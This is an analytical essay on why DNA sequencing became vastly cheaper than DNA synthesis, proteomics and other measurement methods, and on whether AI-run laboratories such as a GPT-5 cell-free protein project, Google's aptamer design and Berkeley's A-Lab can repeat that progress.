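The best evidence for any of the features comes from a change within sequencing. When NHGRI's centres switched from capillary machines to massively parallel ones, they still sequenced DNA, had the same funder and scored errors in much the same way. They were already central facilities with steady demand. The main change was that one preparation now served an enormous number of fragments. The cost of sequencing a genome had been halving every 20 months, and after the switch it halved every 5.

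Parallel reading does not explain the slowdown after 2011, when the machines still had all eight features. In a 2014 post on synthesis.cc, Carlson, a biotechnology analyst who has tracked DNA prices since 2000, blamed the slowdown mainly on Illumina's lack of a serious rival. The features also do not explain which machines succeeded, because those from 454, SOLiD and Helicos read many fragments of the same uniform molecule and all three lost to competitors.

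Cryo-EM is a problem for the whole list of eight features. Its great advance in 2012 and 2013 came from cameras and software that improved each image, and image quality is not on the list. It also gained by eliminating a step, since researchers didn't have to grow crystals. A checklist based on the history of sequencing would probably have left out both.

### Writing DNA instead of reading it

DNA synthesis means making DNA with a chosen sequence. Suppliers make short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, and join them into genes. Synthesis has not become cheaper as fast as sequencing has, which suggests that working with a uniform molecule is not enough to produce large gains.

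In Carlson's (2022) price data, a synthetic gene cost $4 per base in 2003 and 2 cents in 2017, a 200-fold fall. The price of an oligo made in the traditional way, on a small column, fell only threefold, from 15 cents per base to 5. For sequencing, Carlson recommends NHGRI's figures, which imply that the cost per megabase fell about 150,000-fold between October 2003 and July 2015.

The price of gene synthesis fell 200-fold in 14 years, slightly faster than Moore's law, so synthesis did badly only in comparison with sequencing. But that figure may overstate the fall. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising genes for 7 to 15 cents per base pair in August, several times Carlson's price for 2017. The advertised prices may not include discounts for large orders, and Carlson says that suppliers have often sold below cost and then gone bankrupt, so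 some of the earlier prices could not last. A fall from $4 to the 2026 median of 11 cents is 36-fold, which means the price took more than four years to halve, on average.

The chemistry explains much of this. Since the 1980s nearly all suppliers have built oligos one base at a time on a solid surface. In each cycle a small share of the strands fail to gain the next base. If a fraction p of the strands succeed in each cycle, the share that are complete after n cycles is

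yield = pⁿ

*DNA storage* gives an example in which each base is added with 99 percent efficiency, so about 13 percent of 200-base strands are complete. *Evolving a terminal deoxynucleotidyl transferase for commercial enzymatic DNA synthesis* (Forget, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average efficiency is now at least 99.5 percent, which raises the share of complete strands to about 37 percent.

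| Bases added | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length of strand a supplier can make at a given yield, but lowering it is hard, because the last half a percent took decades. Incomplete strands are also only part of the problem, because the chemicals slowly damage the bases already in place.

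Illumina's reads stop at about 150 bases for a similar reason, but sequencing still works with short reads and a few errors, because correct reads of the same position outnumber the wrong ones. A supplier of synthetic DNA has to join physical strands, and a wrong base in one of them ends up in the gene.

DNA synthesis, like sequencing, was parallelized when suppliers learned to make huge numbers of oligos side by side on a chip. *DNA writing technologies moving toward synthetic genomes* (Seydel, 2023) reports the geneticist George Church's estimate that this cut the price "maybe 10,000-fold". *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025) gives a range of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for these oligos, but notes that the prices are hard to pin down. At those prices, enough oligos to write out the human genome once would cost between $30,000 and $3 million,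 but Church says nobody could assemble them, because they contain too many errors.

Parallel production made oligos cheap, but the finished gene remained fairly expensive. If one base in 1,000 is wrong, a gene of 3,000 bases has about a 5 percent chance of being perfect (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and a supplier would have to check 20 copies on average to find a good one. *Quantification of synthetic errors during chemical synthesis of DNA* says that checking and correcting errors have probably become a major part of the total cost. Cheap sequencing helps, but someone still has to separate the copies and grow each one before sequencing it. In March 2026, *Engineered eMutS based magnetic separation system for high-fidelity DNA synthesis* still described errors as pervasive at every stage from the oligos to the finished gene.

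New methods may relax the limit. Several companies build DNA with an enzyme in water, which avoids the harsh chemicals. One of them, Ansa Biotechnologies, announced a strand of 1,005 bases in March 2023. Forget and colleagues at the enzyme company Codexis put a similar enzyme through 32 rounds of laboratory evolution and raised its efficiency 200-fold, to more than 99 percent per step. By the yield formula, this efficiency beats the old chemistry only if it is well above 99 percent, so for now the advantages of enzymes are gentler conditions and the ability to make difficult sequences.

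### Demand that stops at one copy

Carlson attributes the slow fall in synthesis prices to limited demand rather than to chemistry. A better computer chip needs more transistors, so demand for transistors keeps growing, but a company that makes a product with engineered cells needs its DNA sequence synthesized only once, because the cells then copy it. As the price per base fell, customers ordered just enough more DNA to keep the industry's revenue roughly level for ten years. With so little revenue to gain, no company sold a new synthesis machine for a decade after 2011.

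Better chemistry might have created new demand, and more demand might have paid for better chemistry. One case can't separate these explanations. The Protein Structure Initiative bought structures steadily for 15 years and got only a modest fall in cost, which shows that demand is not enough by itself. A breakthrough also doesn't need a large market beforehand. In 2013, when the new cameras had just transformed cryo-EM, the method supplied only 119 structures. Demand probably matters more for the long series of smaller price cuts that follows a breakthrough.

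### Measuring proteins, which nobody can copy

Researchers mostly use mass spectrometry to find out which proteins a sample contains and how much of each. They cut the proteins into short pieces called peptides, separate the peptides in a thin column and give them an electric charge. The machine weighs each peptide, breaks it up and weighs the fragments. Software then searches a database of known proteins for a peptide that would produce those fragments.

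Proteins are harder to sequence than DNA because they contain 20 kinds of amino acid instead of DNA's four bases, cells often modify those amino acids chemically, and no enzyme can copy proteins. *Clinical Proteomics, Quo Vadis?* adds that protein amounts vary hugely and that more than half the peptides in a sample usually go unidentified. A rare protein gives a faint signal, and researchers can't copy the protein to strengthen that signal, as sequencing machines do with DNA fragments.

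The machines have still improved a great deal. Heyndrickx, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Instrument–Software Synergy in Proteomics*, compared eight models released between 2010 and 2024. The oldest typically broke up and weighed about 20 peptides a second, and one of the newest more than 300. In their data, the 2010 model ran for two hours on 5 micrograms of protein, while the newest ones ran for 5 to 15 minutes on a hundredth as much.

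Prices have been slower to follow. In 2025 Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The $10 proteome*, put the usual cost of a sample at between $200 and more than $1,000, and then calculated that $10 was possible:

| Cost per day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Machines and servicing, spread over eight years | $530 |
| Staff | about $405 |
| Reagents and other supplies | $215 |
| Total | about $1,150 |

A machine that takes ten minutes per sample and spends 80 percent of its time measuring can process 115 samples a day, at a calculated cost of $10 each, excluding overheads. If it processed only 12 samples a day, the machines and staff alone would cost about $78 per sample. In their own test, the researchers ran samples at a rate of 126 a day and measured about 8,000 groups of related proteins in the larger samples.

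Their plan is largely to make samples uniform. They would prepare only a few billionths of a gram of any sample, in one tube, and run nearly everything on the same settings. They blame the lack of such standards for much of the gap with sequencing.

Speed has continued to rise. In *Higher-Throughput Proteome Profiling Enabled by Parallelized Pre-Accumulation and Optimized Ion Processing*, Guzman, Rykær and colleagues (2026) identified more than 7,000 proteins per sample with a method they rate at 500 samples a day, or about 426 counting delays between runs. They used a prototype, and several of them work for its manufacturer. In September 2026, *Evaluation of Deep and Dynamic Proteomic Screening Strategies* also cited a user cost of $10, but said access to the best equipment remained uneven. If $10 becomes the normal price, protein measurement will have become 20 to 100 times cheaper, a gain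 far larger than crystallography's but far smaller than sequencing's.

Proteomics also suggests that a known error rate does not by itself bring a large gain. Its software searches for peptides in a second database of reversed, nonexistent proteins, and researchers use the number of matches there to estimate how many matches in the real database are false. They usually accept a false match rate of 1 percent. Laboratories have had this safeguard for years, but their costs have stayed high.

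The inability to copy proteins probably explains only part of the difference. PacBio and Oxford Nanopore machines read single DNA molecules without copying them, yet the cost of supplies for a PacBio genome halved about every eight months between 2015 and 2019. Those machines read many molecules at once, whereas a mass spectrometer mostly measures peptides one after another. The one that Guzman and colleagues used makes at most 270 measurements a second, or about 23 million a day, while a single Ultima sequencing wafer gives 10 billion reads.

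The gap between protein and RNA methods is widest for single cells. For proteins, *High-Throughput Label-free Single-Cell Proteomics Enabled by Multicolumn NanoLC* cites a record of 1,018 cells a day, which researchers reached by labelling cells with a set of 35 chemical tags and measuring them together. For RNA, *Mass Spectrometry-based Solutions for Single-cell Proteomics* reports that a commercial kit can handle up to 2.56 million cells in one run. RNA methods are unlikely to run out of tags because their tags are made of DNA, and a tag of 16 bases can have more than four billion sequences.

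Biologists can gain this advantage by attaching DNA tags to antibodies, which stick to particular proteins, and then counting the tags with a sequencing machine. *Single‐Cell and Spatial Omics* describes such methods as fast but limited by the antibodies available. Each protein needs its own antibody, so the variety of proteins still slows the work, but before the measurement rather than during it.

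### Sending the work to a central facility

A central facility takes samples or orders from many laboratories and sends back data or finished material. It can employ specialists, run every job the same way and find enough work for a machine like Ultima's UG 100, which, according to the 2025 update on synthesis.cc, needs only about an hour of human work to start a run.

XChem is a good example outside sequencing. Academic and industrial users bring their protein crystals to the facility, which hosts well over 30 screens a year, according to Diamond Light Source. A small laboratory that wants one screen would never build the equipment. Diamond now plans an even faster station, K04, for the same purpose. Walker-Gibbons (2026) describes it as ultra-high throughput in *Advancements in the automated data analysis of high-throughput crystallographic fragment screening experiments*.

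In the 1990s many laboratories gave up their own DNA synthesizers and began ordering from large suppliers, with the drawback that they had to wait for delivery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Seydel reports, virologists at Imperial College London could not get the DNA they needed, and a biologist at Columbia University found that waiting for oligos limited the pace of the work. Both groups turned to a benchtop machine that makes strands of up to 120 bases overnight. One supplier that Seydel interviewed delivers genes in about ten days. If each design depends on the results of the last, ten rounds would mean about a hundred days of waiting, even if the DNA were cheap.

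Central facilities can't explain the differences between the cases, because laboratories send out all four kinds of work in the first table and most DNA synthesis. These facilities lower the cost of measurements already suited to mass production, and they work better for large batches than for a series of small experiments.

### How little a few successes can prove

Some features look necessary for a gain of a thousandfold or more. Every step that takes up much of the time or money must improve, which is nearly a matter of arithmetic, as Amdahl's law shows. The switch from capillary machines is strong evidence that the method must also handle many samples at almost no extra cost per sample, which requires samples similar enough to share one preparation. DNA synthesis suggests that errors must also be cheap to correct, but this is a single case and has a rival explanation. Steady demand, usefulness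 for many questions and central facilities seem helpful but not necessary. It is unclear whether a digital output with a known error rate is necessary. No case here made a very large gain without one, but proteomics shows that having one is not enough.

This sorting is fragile, because there are eight features and only six cases, and one case, sequencing, did far better than the rest. Almost anything peculiar to sequencing will seem to explain its success. If a feature has no effect and a coin toss decides whether each case has it, the chance that sequencing has it and the other five lack it is 1 in 64. Someone who considered 20 such features would have about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern. People also already know how a case turned out when they decide whether a feature is "partly" present, which can bias their judgment.

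A deeper problem is that sequencing is famous because its price fell so far, so it can't show what usually happens. Suppose engineers try to improve 100 kinds of measurement, and over 20 years the cost of each halves four times on average, a 16-fold fall, with a standard deviation of three halvings. If the number of halvings follows a bell curve, the cost of the most improved of the 100 will typically have halved between 11 and 12 times, a fall of nearly 3,000-fold. Anyone who knew only that case would overestimate the typical fall by a factor of about 180. These numbers are invented, but people make the same error whenever they judge a field by its most successful case.

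Carlson's price data for DNA include both a large gain and a small one. The graphs, which became known as "Carlson curves", showed the prices of reading and writing DNA together, but people hold up only the line for reading as a model of technical progress. In Carlson's table, the price of column-made oligos fell only threefold in 14 years. Carlson also warns against treating the curves as laws, and expects the price of synthetic DNA to rise at times.

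A fairer test would start with every measurement that some funder tried to make cheaper in a given year, including the forgotten ones. Independent judges would score the features of each before anyone knew the outcome, and someone would compare the costs 20 years later. Until then, the ordinary cases are a better guide than sequencing. Their gains range from about fourfold to 200-fold, measured in different units, and even these cases attracted attention partly because they improved.

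## Whether the precedents carry over to research directed by AI

Sequencing machines, X-ray stations and electron microscopes made measurement faster, but people still chose what to measure and interpreted the results. AI mainly speeds up those two tasks. *Agentic genomics*, for example, describes AI agents that take a request in ordinary language, pick the right programs, download reference data and run a whole analysis of a family's DNA. Preparing and sequencing the DNA still takes as long as before.

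AI could still repeat the success of sequencing if it led to new instruments of similar power. It could also get more discoveries out of the instruments laboratories already have.

### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, made the optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, and that together these "arguably drive >50% of progress in biology". Most of his examples are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as microscopes, DNA sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that a large increase in the number of talented researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and that AI will provide that increase. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most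 fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and run as millions of copies. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to do.

Amodei concludes that with powerful AI, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could make a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time, new hardware needs several versions, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

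A more recent version of the argument doesn't need new tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated rounds of experiment as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and proposes to remove it with laboratories where AI chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In the scientific paper on the same project, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues expect such laboratories to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years.

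### How much of biology follows from its tools

Nobody has measured how much of biology's progress comes from a few major tools. Amodei offers his figure as a guess, and his list includes only tools that succeeded.

Even if the guess is right, getting major tools ten times as often would not by itself make progress ten times as fast. If those tools account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, total progress rises to 5.5 times its old rate (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). A tenfold rise requires the rest of biology to speed up as well, and Amodei does say that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.

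The record of sequencing supports this only in part. Biologists found many genes involved in cancer and other diseases once they could afford to look for them, but the number of new drugs did not grow in the same way. Niko McCarty, a science writer who replied to Amodei, similarly complains in *Levers for Biological Progress* that people have become much better at reading DNA than at understanding it.

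Amodei answers that AI would speed up the understanding too. He thinks biologists underrate AI because they imagine software for analysing data, while he means a virtual biologist that does everything a biologist does. This is a good answer if AI becomes that capable. But the gain would then come from AI doing most of the work of biology, so the history of a few powerful tools would be less relevant.

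### Whether better thinking would produce tools sooner

Amodei gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits the supply of new tools. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. Many of the projects were small, so money was probably not the main constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. Some came long after they first became possible. He writes that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

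CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, because much of the delay before gene editing was spent finding out what the system did. Biologists noticed its repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later. A brilliant researcher might have guessed the system's function earlier, but an important clue came from matching nearby DNA to the sequences of viruses, which required enough sequences to compare.

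Researchers had plenty of ideas for sequencing DNA before they had the machines, and nanopore sequencing took 25 years to get from an idea to a product. Development also takes skilled thinking, which Amodei could fairly say AI would supply, but somebody still has to build each prototype and try it on real samples.

McCarty mainly objects that new tools come from knowing more about how cells work, which biologists learn through slow experiments. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

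Amodei accepts most of these facts. He borrows the economists' idea of a limiting factor. More intelligence does little for a laboratory waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He expects AI to find ways around such limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. McCarty wants biologists to remove the limits first, so that AI has better data to train on. He suggests making DNA synthesis a hundred times cheaper and switching from *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, to *Vibrio natriegens*, which needs less than ten. He also thinks small improvements can matter a great deal. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so making a common method 10 percent faster could save millions of hours a year.

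Drug development adds a further delay. Drugs based on genetic discoveries have been approved, on average, 21 years after the discovery, more than twice the longest period in Amodei's forecast. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective ones get through much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did in nine months. But those vaccines also had enormous funding, and COVID-19 was so common that trials quickly had enough cases to compare. Trials of a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would take longer to gather enough cases, and might have less funding.

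### What faster thinking does to a research cycle

A hypothetical project illustrates how much these delays matter. It needs five rounds of experiments, each starting from the results of the last. Each round takes 100 days: 30 for planning and analysis, 15 for measurement, and 55 for preparing samples and growing cells.

| What changes | Days per cycle | Cycles | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
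| Nothing | 100 | 5 | 500 | 1 |
| Planning and analysis 100 times faster | 70.3 | 5 | 352 | 1.4 |
| Measurement 100 times faster as well | 55.5 | 5 | 277 | 1.8 |
| Better choices also cut five cycles to two | 55.5 | 2 | 111 | 4.5 |
| Preparation and growth also take half as long | 28.0 | 2 | 56 | 8.9 |

The second and third rows illustrate Amdahl's law again. Thinking a hundred times faster saves less than a third of the time, and adding a much faster instrument still doesn't double the project's speed. Choosing better experiments helps more, because each cycle avoided also saves 55 days of preparation and growth. With no other change, going from five cycles to two would make the project 2.5 times as fast.

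The project in this example cannot run ten times faster unless preparation also speeds up. It would have to finish in 50 days, but a single cycle takes longer than that even when planning and measurement take almost no time.

Amodei also expects AI to run many projects in parallel. Ten projects at once would produce ten times as many results in the same 111 days, but they would need ten times the samples, materials and bench space. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and other consumables, rather than staff, dominate the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Using AI for the reasoning therefore does little to reduce that cost.

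The most uncertain number in the table is the fall from five cycles to two. To estimate it for a real project, researchers would have to compare an AI system with another method of choosing experiments, giving both the same budget.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a tube instead of in living cells. The mixture contains an extract of broken-open bacteria, DNA with instructions for the protein, and chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. Smith and colleagues, from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 look for mixtures that make protein more cheaply.

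GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and software rejected any that the laboratory's machines could not carry out. The machines usually tested 78 recipes on each 384-well plate, with four wells for each recipe. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of each mixture showed how much protein it had made. Over six months and six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with more than 28,000 different recipes. The best cut the cost of a gram of protein from a published record low of $698 to $422 and raised the yield by 27 percent.

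GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the reduction in cost. The bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier record mixture. In the new experiments, the machines normally added a fixed, smaller amount of each to every well. The published figures imply that the cost of a litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and that more than four-fifths of the saving came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 found recipes that produced more protein despite these smaller amounts, and it reduced the cost of the other chemicals.

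GPT-5 also had help. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the extract. For the fourth, GPT-5 got internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell which change was responsible. Smith and colleagues compared their result with a published record, so the comparison doesn't show what a conventional optimization program would have found with the same machines.

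Results in the fast test only roughly predicted results in the final one. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, where the best mixtures made roughly four to ten times as much protein as in the 384-well plates, probably because they got more oxygen. Of the six leading recipes, the one that made protein most cheaply in the tubes had the lowest yield in the plates, and the one with the highest yield in the plates came fifth in the tubes. Six recipes and noisy measurements can't prove much, but the mismatch is a small example of the predictive validity problem.

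The result may not carry over well to other proteins either. Smith and colleagues tried one of the leading recipes on twelve of them, and only six were made in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel. A more sensitive test detected nine of the twelve.

This task was well suited to automation. Every well contained nearly the same extract and DNA, brightness was easy to measure, and one plate held dozens of experiments. GPT-5 made few mistakes under these conditions, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the machines, so the project provides little evidence about whether GPT-5 could have set up the experiment itself.

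### DNA strands that bind to proteins

A Google project relied more directly on sequencing. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) used AI to design aptamers, short single strands of DNA that fold and bind to a particular protein. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

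In each round, AI agents proposed roughly 1,000 sequences, and a supplier made them as one mixed pool. Researchers added the pool to magnetic beads coated with the target protein, washed away the strands that did not stick, and sequenced the rest. A strand that had become more common had probably bound to something, but not necessarily the target protein, so researchers also used bare beads and beads with other proteins to help identify strands that stuck to almost anything.

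A round with aptamers took about ten days and cost about $3 per candidate. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round of protein design takes three to six weeks, because each protein needs its own gene, cells and purification. The aptamer strand that the supplier makes is already the finished molecule.

| Share of new designs that bound to their target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
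| Thrombin | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin | 10% | 4% | 34% |

The early thrombin designs failed because the standard pieces of DNA at their ends, needed for copying and sequencing, had paired with the part meant to bind. In the second round for myoglobin, about four-fifths of the strands that bound also stuck to other proteins. The AI used the sequencing counts to trace nearly all of these to one family of compact shapes. It then moved most of the next designs to other shapes, and the later success rates suggest that it was right.

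Ten of the twelve computer scores that Cutts and colleagues tested were about as good as chance, or worse, at predicting which myoglobin designs would bind. The other two measured how well a strand folds and used no information about the protein. An AI relying on these scores would still have needed the experiments.

The rise in success rates doesn't show how much the AI's reasoning contributed, because the study had no comparison group. A simple program that kept the best strands and varied them might also have raised success rates from round to round. Google also switched to a different AI system after the first round, and people did all the bench work.

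To check the pooled results, the researchers made eight of the thrombin strands separately, and six bound. The four strongest were variants of known thrombin binders, while the entirely new designs bound weakly or showed no measurable binding. An aptamer that binds well can be useful in a diagnostic test, but finding one reveals little about how cells work.

The project had nearly all the features that made sequencing fast. All the samples were DNA, a thousand of them were prepared together, and a sequencing machine counted the results. It was possible only because pooled DNA synthesis and sequencing had already become cheap.

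### The A-Lab and the chemists

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials from powders, which are much less convenient to work with than DNA. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had it try to make compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Other software identified the product and chose another recipe if less than half of it was the intended compound. In 17 days the laboratory tried 353 recipes, and the researchers reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

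Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own positions in the crystal. The researchers' main objection was that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, atoms of different elements probably shared positions at random, which would make the product a known compound. The two arrangements can give almost identical X-ray patterns, especially when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming a new material must also check whether known ones would explain the pattern equally well. They judged the automatic fitting of such patterns not yet reliable.

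The A-Lab's researchers later checked the patterns by hand. Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. It also explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if some of its atoms share positions, a result that Leeman and colleagues would not accept as evidence of a new material. The robots clearly made compounds quickly, but the evidence does not support the claim that they discovered 41 new ones.

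Later experiments suggest that the predictions were part of the problem. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three attempts produced a new compound with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted to be the most stable. A fourth produced a new structure, but not the predicted one. In ten, different elements shared positions in the structure. Some targets were already known, including one that a database had wrongly labelled as theoretical.

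*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports similar trouble. The pipeline made 7 of 16 targets, several of which resembled known compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier project that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions. That project stayed within one well-understood family of compounds, so predictions may be much more reliable when the materials are similar.

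The A-Lab ran about 21 recipes a day and had to mix and heat each sample separately. Faster robots would have made the dispute worse, because the software would have produced more doubtful identifications for chemists to check by hand.

### Where a computer can check every step

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can easily and reliably check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without asking a person or using up any material. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs.

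| Work | Uniform input | Cheap, reliable checking | Parallel running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Yes, text | Yes, every step | As many attempts as the computers allow |
| DNA aptamers | Yes | Yes for binding, with control beads | About 1,000 strands in a pool |
| Cell-free protein | Yes | Yes for brightness in the plate | 78 recipes on a plate |
| A-Lab materials | No, powders behave differently | Cheap but not reliable | Four furnaces, one sample per recipe |

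The closest experimental equivalents are tests that end in a DNA count and include controls in the same run. Fragment screening, which uses fragment-free crystals for comparison, is also fairly close. In cell-free synthesis, known amounts of the green protein on every plate provide a similar check.

These checks are still much weaker than a proof assistant's, which can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions. A reliable aptamer count shows only that a strand stuck to a protein under the test conditions. Physical experiments can also fail for reasons nobody has thought to record. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months investigating a failed project before discovering that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

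Errors can enter during interpretation too. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used AI to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The AI suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, and people tested it on retinal cells. According to the AI's analysis, ripasudil increased the cells' ability to take in and digest particles 7.5-fold. A human analysis also found an increase, but only 1.75-fold. The gap is large enough to change which drug looks best, and neither number shows that ripasudil would help a patient.

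*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that studies of automated laboratories state whether they report a design, a synthesized material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. By that standard, the aptamer and cell-free projects reported measured properties, and the A-Lab mistakenly presented synthesized materials as confirmed discoveries.

### AI as a designer of instruments

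AI might help build instruments that let more fields check results cheaply and run experiments in parallel. Amodei expects AI to invent measurement techniques and thinks it could, in theory, design laboratory equipment. So far there is better evidence that AI can improve existing methods than that it can invent new ones.

In the cell-free project, GPT-5 wrote in its notes that results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40 percent. Staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 percent. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, several of which ended up in the best recipes. In the aptamer project, AI worked out how to correct for strands that stuck to bare beads. It also recommended robotic washing and different salts, but the researchers kept the laboratory conditions constant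 and did not try these ideas.

AI can also help connect existing machines. Lee, Yoo and colleagues, in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, say that narrow scope and equipment that worked poorly together held back early automated laboratories. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) presents ProtoPilot, an AI system that writes laboratory procedures and turns them into code for robots, though a person still sets the goal. It also revises procedures that fail, since automated laboratory work rarely succeeds at the first attempt.

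The history of cryo-EM suggests that AI could make a large difference without inventing a new kind of instrument. Correcting for movement produced sharper maps from the same exposures, and continuous recording sped up data collection with no new hardware. People came up with both improvements, but AI should do well on problems of this kind, because a program can try many versions on stored images or in a short session at the microscope and measure the results.

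New hardware and chemistry take longer to test. An AI system could propose a better camera or nanopore in an afternoon, but engineers might then need months to make it. AI would probably help most where development consists of many similar rounds, such as the 32 rounds of evolution that produced Codexis's DNA-making enzyme. If better choices cut the number of rounds in the same proportion as in the worked example, from five to two, Codexis would have needed about 13.

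The history of DNA synthesis suggests that a new instrument also needs customers. AI systems that propose thousands of designs could eventually increase demand for synthetic DNA, but current projects add little. Google ordered about 4,400 strands for its entire aptamer campaign, which at $3 each, including reagents, comes to roughly $13,000.
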